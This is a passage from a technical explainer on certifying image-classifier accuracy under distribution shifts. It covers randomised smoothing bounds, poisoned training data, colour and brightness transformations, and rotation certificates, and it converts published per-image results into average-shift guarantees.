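because the actual distance c is one of the values of t over which the right side takes its minimum. Averaging over the transport plan, whose average distance is at most ε, gives

accuracy after the shift ≥ max over λ ≥ 0 of { E[min over t ≥ 0 of (Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ) + λt)] − λε }.

This bound is never weaker than Theorem 1's, because moving an input by a distance t lowers its p by at most ψ(t). The two bounds agree if every input has p = Φ(ε/2σ).

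For a given penalty on distance moved, the worst adversary lowers the success probability of every input it moves to the same level. It leaves an input in place if its success probability is already below that level, or if it is so robust that it would have to move too far to reach it. In the CIFAR-10 example with ε = 0.10, the common level is 27.4%. The adversary moves the 16% of images with a success probability of 50% by 0.15 each, and the 19% with a success probability of 84.1% by 0.40 each. This uses the whole budget, because 0.16 × 0.15 + 0.19 × 0.40 = 0.10. The total loss is 14.4 points, so the guarantee is 51.2%, up from 49.7% with Theorem 1.

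At ε = 0.05, the sharper bound raises the guarantee only from 57.6% to 58.2%, but at ε = 0.25 it raises it from 27.3% to 34.5%. The sharper bound requires an estimate of p for every test image, which takes most of the computation needed for radii. A user interested in small shifts loses little by using the 25-second calculation instead.

Zargarbashi and colleagues apply the same per-input formula, with a fixed budget, to conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that includes the right one with a chosen probability. With one noise draw per input, their sets are about as small as those of BinCP, an earlier method that needs some 70 to 110 draws. They prove that the formula is convex in p, so its average over all inputs is at least its value at the average p. For accuracy, this means that if the average success probability is a and no input moves further than r, accuracy is at least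 Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − r/σ). With a = 90%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, that is 86.0%.

The result doesn't hold for an average budget of the same size. Suppose about 28% of inputs have a success probability of 64% and the rest are certain to succeed, so the average is again 90%. An adversary with an average budget of 0.1 can move each of the weaker inputs by 0.36, which may lower accuracy to 82.2%. Theorem 1 guarantees 82.0%, so its bound is nearly tight in this case.

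In *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020) derived an earlier bound that also adds a multiplier times the budget to an average worst case. Their worst case is a maximum of the network's training loss under noise, and finding it takes a separate search for each input. Noise smooths the loss enough to make the search tractable for small budgets. They approximate the maximum by projected gradient descent, so the bound would be too optimistic if the search stopped short of the maximum. They also measure the shift after adding the noise, so the noise uses up part of the budget. The bound above needs only p for each input, and its inner minimum involves a known function of one variable.

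### Attacks with an average budget

Kumar and colleagues tested the theorem on adversarial attacks measured in ℓ2 distance. For CIFAR-10, they used the ResNet-110 networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images. For SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, they trained smaller ResNet-20 networks. The Wasserstein distance of the shift an attacker causes is at most the average size of the attacker's changes, so a certificate for budget ε covers every attack whose average change is at most ε.

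As a baseline, they attacked an ordinary network without added noise. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method, to search for the smallest change to each image that would make the network fail. The attacker then applied only the changes smaller than a threshold and left all other images unchanged. This is the greedy strategy behind the conversion bound, with the sizes of successful attacks used in place of the unknown distances to failure. Varying the threshold produced a curve of accuracy against average change. For each threshold, they used a 99% upper confidence bound on the average change over the full data distribution.

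They plot the results as curves without tabulating them, and describe a large gap between the randomised predictor's certified accuracy and the undefended network's accuracy under attack. The true gap could be larger, because the certified accuracy is a lower bound and a better attack could reduce the undefended network's accuracy further. But an undefended network is easy to beat, and beating it doesn't show that a randomised predictor is better than a majority vote or a network trained to resist attacks.

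A second attacker gave every image the same expected budget. If an image needed a change larger than the budget, the attacker made that change with a probability low enough to keep its expected size within the budget, and left the image unchanged the rest of the time. This avoids estimating the average change from data, but it can't fully exploit an average budget because the attacker allots as much to robust images as to fragile ones.

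Attacking the randomised predictor itself is harder, because no change to an image is certain to succeed. For each image, Kumar and colleagues ran projected gradient descent at 16 sizes from 0.125 to 2, with 128 noise draws to estimate each gradient. They chose the largest size at which the rise in the error rate, divided by the size of the change, exceeded a threshold, and left the image unchanged if no size did. They used one set of 100 noise draws to choose the size and another to measure the final accuracy, since reusing the first set would have made the attack look stronger than it was. It made little difference whether the attack optimised the loss of the averaged output or the average loss of single outputs.

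This attack is probably not the strongest possible. The derivation of the sharper bound suggests choosing the perturbation size that maximises the rise in error minus a penalty for the movement. The attack instead uses the largest size with a good average rise in error per unit of movement, which is usually larger, so it moves some images too far and has less movement left for others. The gap between the attacked accuracy and the certificate therefore reflects weaknesses in the attack as well as slack in the theorem.

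### Poisoned training data

Theorem 1 bounds changes in accuracy in both directions, so a user can also draw conclusions about the original distribution from accuracy on the shifted one. Kumar and colleagues apply this to "unlearnable" datasets, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021. The publisher of such a dataset slightly alters every image so that a network trained on the data scores well on other images from the same release but badly on clean ones. People can use this technique to keep their photographs from serving as training data, but a fraudulent seller could also use it to make a worthless classifier look good on the validation set supplied with it.

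If poisoning changes each image by at most ε in ℓ2 distance, the clean and poisoned distributions are at most ε apart. A randomised predictor's accuracy on clean images is then at least its accuracy on poisoned validation images minus ψ(ε). The buyer can compute this bound without clean images but needs to know ε.

The original attack adjusts the changes for all images together while training a stand-in network. This makes the images statistically dependent, so a guarantee estimated from a validation set may not extend to new data. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the stand-in network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, which they then discarded. They used the finished network to poison another 20,000 training images and 10,000 validation images one by one, and kept the 10,000 test images clean. They compare this to a camera that uses a factory-installed network to spoil its own photographs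 as training data. In an adaptive version, the attacker also accounted for the noise by averaging over eight random draws of it when training the stand-in network and creating the changes.

The modified attack still worked against an undefended network, giving high accuracy on the poisoned validation images and low accuracy on the clean test images. With random noise of σ = 0.4 in training and use, the two accuracies stayed close even for large changes. However, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that overall accuracy fell substantially, which may be due partly to the noise and partly to the poisoning.

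The guarantee thus prevents a misleading validation score, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can train a good classifier on the poisoned data. It gives a lower bound on clean accuracy only after training, when the validation accuracy is known. If the poison makes the predictor inaccurate on both clean and poisoned images, the theorem still holds, and the person protecting the photographs has partly succeeded.

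The accuracy floor could be higher in this experiment, because each image moves by at most ε and the fixed-budget formula from conformal prediction therefore applies. If validation accuracy were 90% and ε and σ were both 0.4, Theorem 1 would guarantee 51.7% accuracy on clean images, while the fixed-budget formula would guarantee 61.1%.

*Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the theorem, later used the same argument to derive a limit on detectors of AI-generated images. The closer the distributions of real and generated images are, the less well a detector that is stable under noise can tell them apart.

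## Colour, hue and brightness shifts

Pixel distance is a poor measure of lighting changes. Adding 0.1 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5. Under Theorem 1 with pixel noise of σ = 1, accuracy could fall by up to 99.4 points for this shift, although a person would find the image hardly any more difficult to recognise. Kumar and colleagues therefore add noise to the settings of a colour filter instead of the pixels, and measure the shift in those settings.

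### The transformation distance

A transformation T takes an image x and a parameter θ and returns an altered image T(x, θ). The parameter can be one number, such as a hue angle, or several, such as one scaling per colour channel. The transformation distance is the size of the smallest parameter that turns one image into another:

d(x₁, x₂) = min{‖θ‖ : T(x₁, θ) = x₂}.

If no parameter transforms one image into the other, the distance between them is infinite. When this distance is used as the transport cost between images with the same label, the shift budget ε limits the average size of the parameter.

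The guarantee needs T(x, 0) = x and a property called additive composability. Applying parameter a and then parameter b must give the same image as applying a + b once:

T(T(x, a), b) = T(x, a + b).

The randomised predictor draws a random parameter δ and passes T(x, δ) to the base network. If a shift has turned x into T(x, θ), the noisy copy is T(T(x, θ), δ), which equals T(x, θ + δ). Both noisy copies are therefore transformations of the same x, one with parameter δ and the other with θ + δ. Applying the same function to two random quantities can't increase the total variation between them, so the total variation between the noisy copies is at most that between δ and θ + δ, which is at most ψ(‖θ‖). The rest of the proof of Theorem 1 is unchanged, and the sharper bound of the previous section still holds for Gaussian noise.

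The advantage is that the noise now disturbs at most three numbers instead of 3,072, so a network can tolerate far more of it.

### Colour shifts

The colour shift starts from an image whose largest value in any channel is 1. It multiplies the red, green and blue channels by 2^θ_R, 2^θ_G and 2^θ_B respectively, then divides all three by the largest resulting value. For example, θ = (1, −1, 0) doubles red, halves green and leaves blue unchanged before the division.

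An image with a single pixel (1, 0.5, 0.25) is enough to check composability:

| Parameter | Scaled values | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1, −1, 0) | (2, 0.25, 0.25) | 2 | (1, 0.125, 0.125) |
| then (−2, 2, 1) | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 0.5 | (0.5, 1, 0.5) |
| Sum (−1, 1, 1), applied once | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | 1 | (0.5, 1, 0.5) |

Both routes give the same pixel because the two divisors, 2 and 0.5, multiply to 1, the divisor of the direct route. The same holds for larger images, since multiplying a channel by a number multiplies its largest value by that number.

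The division also shortens some distances, because scaling all three channels equally no longer changes the image. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) produce the same image, so doubling red has a distance of 0.82 rather than 1 if the image contains all three colours.

Kumar and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the three exponents and compare the certified accuracy with the accuracy of an ordinary network on randomly recoloured CIFAR-10 images. The certified accuracy is often higher. For this comparison they trained the certified network with noise of σ = 0.8 but ran it with σ = 10.

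The ordinary network probably does worse at a given budget than their plot shows. They plot each random shift at the average length of its parameter, 1.60 standard deviations, but removing the common scaling, which has no effect, lowers that average to 1.25. They also acknowledge that a deliberately chosen shift could hurt the ordinary network more than a random one.

### Brightness and saturation

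The HSV colour format describes a pixel by its hue (an angle on the colour circle), its saturation (how strong the colour is) and its value, or brightness. The brightness and saturation shift adds one constant to every pixel's brightness and another to every pixel's saturation. Each constant is (2^θ − 1) times the image's average for that quantity, so θ = 1 doubles the average. The shift then divides both quantities by the largest value among them.

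If three pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the average is 0.6, and θ = 1 raises them to 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. Provided no saturation exceeds 1.6, dividing by 1.6 gives 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, so the image becomes brighter and loses contrast.

Here the noise is uniform: the program draws each of the two parameters between 0 and a. The possible parameters form a square with side a, and a shift slides the square. The old and new squares overlap in a share (1 − θ_S/a)(1 − θ_V/a) of their area, and the total variation is the remaining share. For a given sum θ_S + θ_V, the overlap is smallest when only one parameter changes. In ℓ1 distance, this gives

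ψ(ε) = min(ε/a, 1).

With a = 12, a shift of (3, 0) costs at most 3/12, or 25 points, while (1.5, 1.5) costs at most 23.4.

| Shift budget ε | Largest loss, colour, Gaussian with σ = 10 | Largest loss, brightness and saturation, uniform with a = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 8.3 points |
| 3 | 11.9 points | 25 points |
| 6 | 23.6 points | 50 points |
| 12 | 45.1 points | 100 points |

The two columns use different units, so they don't show which shift is easier to certify.

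Noise this strong leaves little contrast in the image. At θ_V = 6, the middle of the range for a = 12, the three brightness values above become 0.979, 0.990 and 1.0, even if the saturation causes no further division. They span only about five steps on the 0-to-255 scale, so the network has to recognise objects from tiny differences in brightness. Kumar and colleagues used a = 12 on a network trained with a = 8 in their comparison with an ordinary network. They plot the certified accuracy for several noise levels but don't tabulate it, and they find similar trends on SVHN.

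### Guarantees that do not fall with the budget

A hue shift rotates the hue of every pixel by the same angle. Kumar and colleagues smooth the network with a random hue rotation, uniform over the whole circle. Adding any fixed rotation leaves that distribution unchanged, so ψ is zero. A network trained on the same random rotations has a certified accuracy of 87.9% on CIFAR-10 at every shift budget.

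Random channel selection makes the prediction invariant to colour shifts. The program picks the red, green or blue channel with equal probability, scales its largest value to 1 and sets the other two channels to zero. A colour shift only rescales channels, so it can't affect the result. For a network trained with colour noise of σ = 0.8, the certified accuracy is 87.1% at every budget. This figure comes from the same 25-second calculation as the pixel-noise certificates.

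The curve is flat because the noise erases exactly the information that the shift could change. An image and its shifted version produce identical distributions of noisy copies, so no network could distinguish them. Other colour information survives. In a photograph of a red car on grass, the car stays brighter than the grass in the red channel and darker in the green one. Rotating all hues by the same angle also preserves the difference in hue between the car and the grass.

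Gaussian colour noise approaches random channel selection as σ goes to infinity, and it is already close at σ = 10. At that level, a shift of one standard deviation multiplies a channel by about 1,000. If the three channels start with equal maxima, the second-strongest channel falls below one step on the 0-to-255 scale in about 44% of draws, and it has at most a sixteenth of the strongest channel's brightness in about 69%. Even when two channels stay visible, their ratio gives little information about the original colours, because doubling red changes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio by 1, while the noise in that logarithm has a standard deviation of 14.

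For large shifts, it is better to take the approach to its limit. The σ = 10 guarantee loses 12.9 points at a budget of 3.25, so at larger budgets it must be below 87.1%, even if the predictor is perfect on unshifted images.

Normalizing the image can give a flat curve for these families without noise. Dividing each channel by its own maximum removes every colour shift and keeps all three channels. For brightness and saturation, a program could subtract each one's minimum over the image, then divide both by the larger of the two remaining ranges. Neither result changes under the corresponding shift, so an ordinary network that takes it as input is equally accurate before and after. Kumar and colleagues don't test this alternative, which would be a more demanding baseline than an undefended network and would give deterministic predictions.

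Whether the erased information matters depends on the task. CIFAR-10 has classes such as ships and horses, which a network can mostly tell apart by shape. A machine that sorts ripe from unripe tomatoes would be useless with full hue noise, and its certified accuracy would be flat and low.

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) attacked robot-control models with a coloured spotlight. In three sets of simulated tasks, the best attack reduced an ordinary model's success rate to 0%, while a model trained with random changes to hue (up to 180° either way), saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness still succeeded between 47.2% and 93.2% of the time. On a real robot arm, however, this kind of training lowered the success rate without an attack from 78.8% to at most 48.8% on tasks such as choosing between a red and a blue ball. Keeping the hue fixed in training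 while varying the other properties raised it to 95.0%.

Their network still received the true colours when it was used and had learned to ignore them, whereas a randomised predictor with full hue noise never receives them. If the scene is a single ball against a grey background, and the red and blue versions differ only in hue, no training could teach the randomised predictor to name the ball's colour.

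### Where composability breaks

The proof for brightness and saturation covers only non-negative parameters. With θ_V = −1, the brightness values 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 would each fall by 0.3, making the first −0.1. Clipping it to zero would change the average, which the next shift depends on. The restriction excludes much ordinary dimming. For almost any photograph, no shift in the family halves every pixel's brightness while leaving its saturation unchanged.

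Camera sensors can also change colours in ways that can't be reversed. If a sensor doubles a red value of 200, it records the maximum of 255, and halving that gives 127.5 instead of 200. The colour shift avoids this by dividing the whole image by its largest value, but a saturated sensor doesn't rescale the image this way.

Rounding to 8 bits also breaks composability. A value of 101 divided by 16 becomes 6.3, which the file stores as 6, and multiplying by 16 then gives 96. If the shifted image is rounded before the program adds noise, the stored image is usually not an exact colour shift of the original. Strictly, its transformation distance is then infinite, so even a flat guarantee doesn't cover it. Rounding the noisy copy just before classification is harmless, because the same rounding applies to the copies of both images.

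Adding pixel noise after the colour noise would account for rounding error, but it would weaken the guarantee. Rounding moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.06 in ℓ2 distance. With pixel noise of σ = 0.25, the guarantee would have to allow for an accuracy loss of about 10 percentage points from rounding alone, and more if the colour noise magnifies the rounding error. Interpolation causes a related problem for rotations.

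Any other change outside the family, such as a raindrop on the lens, also makes the distance infinite. If it affects only a small share of the images, a user can count those images as errors. For example, if 1% of the shifted images fall outside the family and the average parameter for the rest is within the budget, the guarantee drops by one more percentage point. Counting errors this way doesn't help if every image also changes in some way outside the family, which may well happen when real lighting changes.

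Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their distances are fixed in advance and may not suit more complicated shifts, such as perceptual changes. They suggest learned transformations as a next step, and in their preprint they list weather, user preferences and facial expressions as harder cases.

### Lighting certificates for individual images

Certified radii can also be measured in a transformation distance. The conversion bound works with any transport cost, so a list of radii in units of brightness gives a guarantee for shifts in brightness.

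*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) requires less than additive composability. Applying a transformation with parameter α and then with β must equal applying it once with some parameter γ(α, β), which need not be the sum. Contrast changes multiply, for example, though their logarithms add. Changing brightness and contrast together is less simple, because doubling the contrast also doubles an earlier change in brightness. *TSS* (2020) certifies an image against every combination of the two within chosen limits by checking only two extreme settings.

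On ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues certify 69% of images for brightness changes of up to 0.4 in either direction, about the same as two earlier methods (67% and 68%). They certify 68% for contrast factors between 0.6 and 1.4. Measuring contrast by the base-2 logarithm of its factor gives a radius of 0.485. The one-point conversion, A(t) − ε/t, turns these figures into guarantees for an average budget.

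| Average shift ε | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56.5% | 57.7% |
| 0.10 | 44.0% | 47.4% |
| 0.20 | 19.0% | 26.8% |

These figures leave out the sampling corrections.

The lighting certificates in *CC-Cert* (2021) cannot supply radii for this calculation because they are only probabilistic, like the radius in *PROVEN*. However, the experiments in *CC-Cert* show that combined changes can be much harder to withstand than single ones. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 58.4% accuracy in tests with brightness changes of up to 40%, 91.6% with contrast changes of up to 40%, and 0% when both could vary.

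Verifiers can certify a network against changes in brightness without adding noise. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) creates the darkest and brightest versions of an image and checks every mixture of these and the original. This works because adding a constant to all pixels moves an image along a straight line, so the mixtures include every brightness in between. Many systems lack such a guarantee. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which protects the image fingerprints used to find near-duplicates, certifies an ℓ2 radius but tests colour changes only empirically.

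## Rotations and other transformations that resample the image

A rotation moves the picture across the pixel grid, whereas a colour shift leaves every pixel in place. For each pixel of the rotated image, a program works out where that point lay in the original. The point usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the four nearest values, which is called bilinear interpolation. Scaling, shearing and translation by a fraction of a pixel need the same step.

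### Why two rotations do not add up

One row of pixels is enough to show the effect. Each half-pixel move replaces a value with the average of two neighbours:

| Operation | Resulting row |
|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Half a pixel to the right | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Another half pixel to the right | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
| One whole pixel to the right, in one step | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |

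The last two rows should be equal, but they are an ℓ2 distance of 0.61 apart. Moving the second row half a pixel back doesn't restore the original either, because doing so blurs the white pixel again. Similarly, rotating an image by 15° twice doesn't give the same pixels as rotating it by 30° once, an example from *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification* by Li, Weber and colleagues. The difference between the two-step and the one-step result is the interpolation error.

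Theorem 1, Kumar and colleagues' guarantee for randomised predictors, therefore doesn't apply directly. Suppose a predictor rotates its input by a random angle δ. If a shift has already rotated the image by θ, the network receives T(T(x, θ), δ), but the proof requires this to equal T(x, θ + δ). The first image is blurrier because it was interpolated twice. A network could in principle detect the extra blur and answer wrongly whenever it is present, so a small average angle doesn't by itself limit the loss of accuracy.

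Adding pixel noise can make the theorem apply again, but it weakens the guarantee. Suppose the predictor rotates its input at random and then adds Gaussian noise to every pixel. If the interpolation error never exceeds E, the triangle inequality for total variation limits the accuracy loss to ψ(ε) for the random angle plus ψ(E) for the pixel noise. This bound is derived here from Theorem 1 and is not a published result. With pixel noise of σ = 0.25, an E of 0.5 adds 68.3 points to the bound. A single white pixel in the row above produced an error of 0.61, so the added loss could easily leave no guarantee at all.

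A few transformations avoid this problem. Quarter turns of a square image map pixels exactly onto pixels, and so do whole-pixel translations that wrap around the edges. Whole-pixel translation with mirrored edges is not composable, although *TSS*, the paper behind Li, Weber and colleagues' method, treats it as if it were. Moving the row 1, 2, 3 one pixel to the right and back loses the 3, and mirroring can't restore it. This matters little in practice, because a program can check the finite number of whole-pixel translations one by one.

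### Why the conversion still works

The derivation of the conversion bound never transforms an image that has already been transformed. For rotations, with the transformation distance as the cost, the cost of moving an image x to x′ is the smallest angle that turns x into x′. Let d(x) be the smallest angle at which the classifier gets the rotated x wrong. The derivation needs only that the cost is at least d(x) whenever the classifier gets x′ wrong. This holds by definition, because x′ is either a rotation of x that causes an error or not a rotation of x at all, in which case the cost is infinite. As before, a certified angle r(x) ≤ d(x) can replace d(x).

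This cost is not a true distance because rotating x′ back doesn't return x. The lowest-cost plan from the original data to the rotated data may have an average cost of 5° while every plan in the other direction has infinite cost. A user therefore has to measure the shift from the original distribution, which supplied the test images. Unlike Theorem 1, the conversion for rotations doesn't allow conclusions about clean data from accuracy on altered data.

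Budgets can't be added together either. If one program straightens scanned pages by 5° and a second program rotates the saved files by another 5°, the result generally isn't a 10° rotation of any original scan, so a guarantee for 10° doesn't cover it.

### Sampling angles densely

*TSS* certifies a majority-vote classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the pixels, not to the angle. To certify an image for every rotation between −30° and 30°, a program proceeds as follows:

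1. Choose several hundred evenly spaced angles in the range and rotate the original image to each.
2. Compute an upper bound M on the ℓ2 distance between the image at any angle in the range and the nearest sampled image.
3. At each sampled angle, estimate how often the network gives the correct class under noise, and compute the usual ℓ2 radius.
4. Certify the whole range if every one of these radii exceeds M.

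Every rotated image then lies inside a certified ball around some sampled image. *TSS* also calls M an interpolation error, but M measures the gap between samples, so "sampling gap" is clearer here.

The second step requires a proof about infinitely many angles. Between each pair of neighbouring samples, the program computes the distances at a few hundred or thousand intermediate angles. To cover the angles between those, it adds a margin based on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. Rotation can also change a pixel abruptly by bringing a padded corner into view, so the method blackens everything outside the largest centred circle. The classifier must do this to every image, including upright ones.

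The intermediate angles need no runs of the network, which makes them cheap. They matter a great deal, as *TSS* shows for CIFAR-10 images under rotations of up to 10° and brightness changes of up to 10%, with σ = 0.05:

| Sampled angles | Intermediate angles per interval | Average bound on the sampling gap | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 2,000 | 0.05 | 70.2% |
| 556 | 200 | 0.13 | 42.0% |
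| 56 | 2,000 | 0.32 | 1.2% |
| 56 | 200 | 0.50 | 0% |

With this noise and 10,000 draws, no ℓ2 radius can exceed about 0.15, so a gap of 0.32 rules out almost every image. More noise allows a coarser search, and raising σ to 0.12 increases the second row from 42.0% to 60.4%.

To save time, the program draws noise in batches and moves on to the next angle as soon as the radius exceeds M. Stopping early normally invalidates a Clopper–Pearson bound, but the certificate still holds here because *TSS* divides its allowed failure probability of 0.1% by the number of angles, which is stricter than necessary. A false certificate requires the program to pass one particular bad angle, and with batches of 256 it checks that angle at most 40 times. The total failure probability therefore stays within 0.1% if there are at least 40 sampled angles.

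For rotations of up to ±30°, *TSS* certified 63.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 30.4% on ImageNet. Certification took 141 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 39 minutes per ImageNet image. Under the strongest attack that *TSS* tried, accuracy was 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 37.8% on ImageNet, so better proofs could raise the certified accuracy of these classifiers by at most 5.6 and 7.4 points. On ImageNet, the method also lowers ordinary accuracy from 74.4% to 46.2%.

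### Smoothing over the angle

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, add the noise to the rotation angle instead. Their classifier rotates the image by many random angles and takes a majority vote, so the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is in degrees. Interpolation error would break this proof, so they add a second layer of smoothing, in which each vote comes from an inner classifier that is itself a majority vote under pixel noise. If the inner classifier's ℓ2 radius exceeds the interpolation error, its prediction is the same whether the image was interpolated once or twice.

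An error bound E that held for every random angle would be very large, so the method uses one that holds with probability at least 1 − ρ and subtracts ρ from p in the radius formula. For the attacker's angle, the bound must always hold, so the method splits the allowed range of angles into small intervals and propagates lower and upper limits for each pixel.

They offer different guarantees for different uses. At deployment, only the rotated image x′ is available, and the goal is to certify that the original would have received the same label. For pixel noise, a certificate around x′ is enough because the original lies in the same ball, but this doesn't work for rotations. Their strongest method therefore reconstructs a set that contains every image that could have produced x′, and bounds the interpolation error over all of them. The conversion doesn't need this step because the original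 test images are available, so it can use their certificates for original images, which require less computation.

One variant that needs less computation estimates E once from the training data and proves that the estimate holds for at least a share q of images. A conversion can use it by adding 1 − q to the error. Fischer and colleagues report certified robustness to rotations within ±30° for half of the inputs on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet. But *TSS* notes that on ImageNet they only estimated the interpolation error by sampling, so those certificates hold against a particular random attack and not against every angle. The conversion therefore can't use angles certified this way.

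### Bounding each pixel over a range of angles

DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, works without noise. It encloses the set of rotated images and passes the enclosure to bound propagation, the layer-by-layer method for verifying networks. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe its three steps for each pixel:

1. Compute the pixel's value at a few sampled angles and find the straight line that stays below all of them with the smallest average gap.
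2. Bound how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
3. Lower the line until it is below the pixel's value at every angle, including those between samples.

Suppose a pixel has the values 0.50, 0.56 and 0.58 at 0°, 1° and 2°. The best line below these points starts at 0.50 and rises by 0.04 per degree. Suppose also that the gap between the pixel's value and this line can change by at most 0.1 per degree, and that a program checks the gap in the middle of every 0.1° interval. Every angle is then within 0.05° of a check, so the gap can be at most 0.005 smaller than the smallest gap found. If the smallest gap found is zero, lowering the line by 0.005 puts it at or below the pixel's value at every angle. A second line bounds the pixel's value from above.

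All these lines depend on the same angle, so bound propagation can account for how the pixels change together. The lines are still loose over wide ranges of angles, so verifiers split the range into pieces.

DeepG finds its lines with a general optimisation program and its corrections with an iterative search, both slow. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues replace the first with a formula and the second with a fixed grid that a graphics card can process in one pass. In their tests, the time per CIFAR-10 image for ±10° fell from 2,390 seconds to 7.6, with the same 65% of images certified. (The old method ran on an ordinary processor, so the hardware explains part of the gain.)

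Because the new method is faster, it can also use smaller pieces, which makes it more precise. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 30°, its certified accuracy rose from 86% with 6° pieces to 98% with 1° pieces. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses bent lines that follow each pixel more closely. It certified 91% with 6° pieces but took 28 seconds per image, while the new method reached 98% in 0.4 seconds.

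Larger images remain hard to certify. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the 2026 method certified 18% of images against rotations of up to ±5°, using a network not specially trained to handle them.

### Converting certified angles

Kumar and colleagues certify accuracy under Wasserstein shifts in colour, hue, brightness and saturation, but not rotation. The papers on rotation above certify one image at a time. None of these papers states an accuracy guarantee for a Wasserstein shift of rotation angles. The converted figures below are calculated from their published tables and are not published guarantees.

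Suppose a hypothetical classifier has a certified accuracy of 70% at ±10° and 50% at ±30°. The staircase rule gives an area of 0.7 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 17 up to T = 30°. For an average rotation of 5°, the guaranteed accuracy is (17 − 5)/30 = 40%. Stopping at T = 10° would give only (7 − 5)/10 = 20%.

Most papers report a single angle for each network, which leaves only the one-point bound A(t) − ε/t:

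| Method and data | Certified accuracy | Bound at an average of 1° | Bound at an average of 5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TSS*, CIFAR-10 | 70.6% at ±10° | 60.6% | 20.6% |
| *TSS*, ImageNet | 30.4% at ±30° | 27.1% | 13.7% |
| Fischer and colleagues, CIFAR-10, as quoted in *TSS* | 22% at ±30° | 18.7% | 5.3% |
| Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, handwritten digits | 98% at ±30° | 94.7% | 81.3% |
| Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 65% at ±10° | 55.0% | 15.0% |
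| Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, TinyImageNet | 18% at ±5° | 0% | 0% |

The number of test images can affect the guarantee more than the certified accuracy does. The 65% certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 comes from 100 images, so the sampling correction of 18.6 points lowers the guarantee at 1° from 55.0% to 36.4%. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues also certify 63.1% at ±10° for a differently trained network, on 10,000 images. The correction lowers that network's guarantee at 1° from 53.1% to 51.2%.

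*TSS* gives more points on the curve for one CIFAR-10 classifier: 63.6% at ±30°, 57.6% at ±40°, 48.2% at ±50° and 37.4% at ±60°. The 70.6% at ±10° comes from a classifier trained differently, so it can't extend this curve. For scaling, another classifier has 58.8%, 53.6%, 51.0% and 43.4% at size changes of 30%, 35%, 40% and 50%.

| Average shift, in degrees or per cent of size | Rotation, converted bound | Rotation, highest possible with the full list of angles | Scaling, converted bound |
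|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.6% | 82.6% | 79.8% |
| 1 | 60.3% | 79.3% | 55.5% |
| 5 | 49.6% | 65.9% | 44.7% |
| 10 | 39.3% | 53.8% | 34.4% |
| 20 | 22.3% | 37.4% | 14.4% |

The first row is plain accuracy. In the other rows, the sampling correction for 500 images and the small chance of a false certificate subtract another 8.4 points, leaving 41.2% for an average rotation of 5°.

The large gap between the two rotation columns comes from the missing part of the curve below 30°. Filling in that part would take little extra work, because a program that checks angles outwards from zero can record where the first check fails, which gives a certified angle for every image. The same method works with DeepG's pieces.

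At an average rotation of 5°, the best T is 40°. In the worst case the staircase allows, the shift rotates 14% of the images by 30° or 40° and leaves the others upright. A user who expects a small average rotation therefore still benefits from certificates for large rotations. The *TSS* classifier trained for ±10° has the higher certified accuracy at the angle it was trained for, but its guarantee at an average rotation of 5° is 20.6%, compared with 49.6% for the classifier trained for ±30°.

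### Combining rotation with other changes

Real images rarely rotate without changing in other ways. DeepG's linear bounds can cover any composition of such transformations, as *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) notes in extending them to three-dimensional data. *TSS* adds brightness and small pixel changes to its rotation certificates by requiring a larger ℓ2 radius at each sampled angle. With pixel noise σ, brightness noise σ_b, brightness changes of up to b and pixel changes of ℓ2 size up to s, the radius must exceed

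√((M + s)² + (σb/σ_b)²).

The noise levels thus determine how much of the radius a brightness change uses. Adding 0.2 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image moves it an ℓ2 distance of 11, but with σ = 0.05 and σ_b = 0.2 the change counts as only 0.05 in this formula. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy for rotations within ±30° falls from 63.6% to 61.4% when brightness may also change by 20%, while an ordinary network's accuracy under attack falls from 21.4% to 9.0%.

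For a Wasserstein guarantee, the user also has to choose an exchange rate. The cost of a combined change could be the angle in degrees plus k times the brightness change in percentage points. A certificate for ±30° and ±20 points then gives a certified radius of 30 or 20k, whichever is smaller. With the certified accuracy of 61.4%, a budget of 5 gives:

| Rate k, in degrees per point | Certified radius | Guaranteed accuracy | Average brightness change covered, without rotation |
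|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 11.4% | 10 points |
| 1 | 20 | 36.4% | 5 points |
| 1.5 | 30 | 44.7% | 3.3 points |
| 3 | 30 | 44.7% | 1.7 points |

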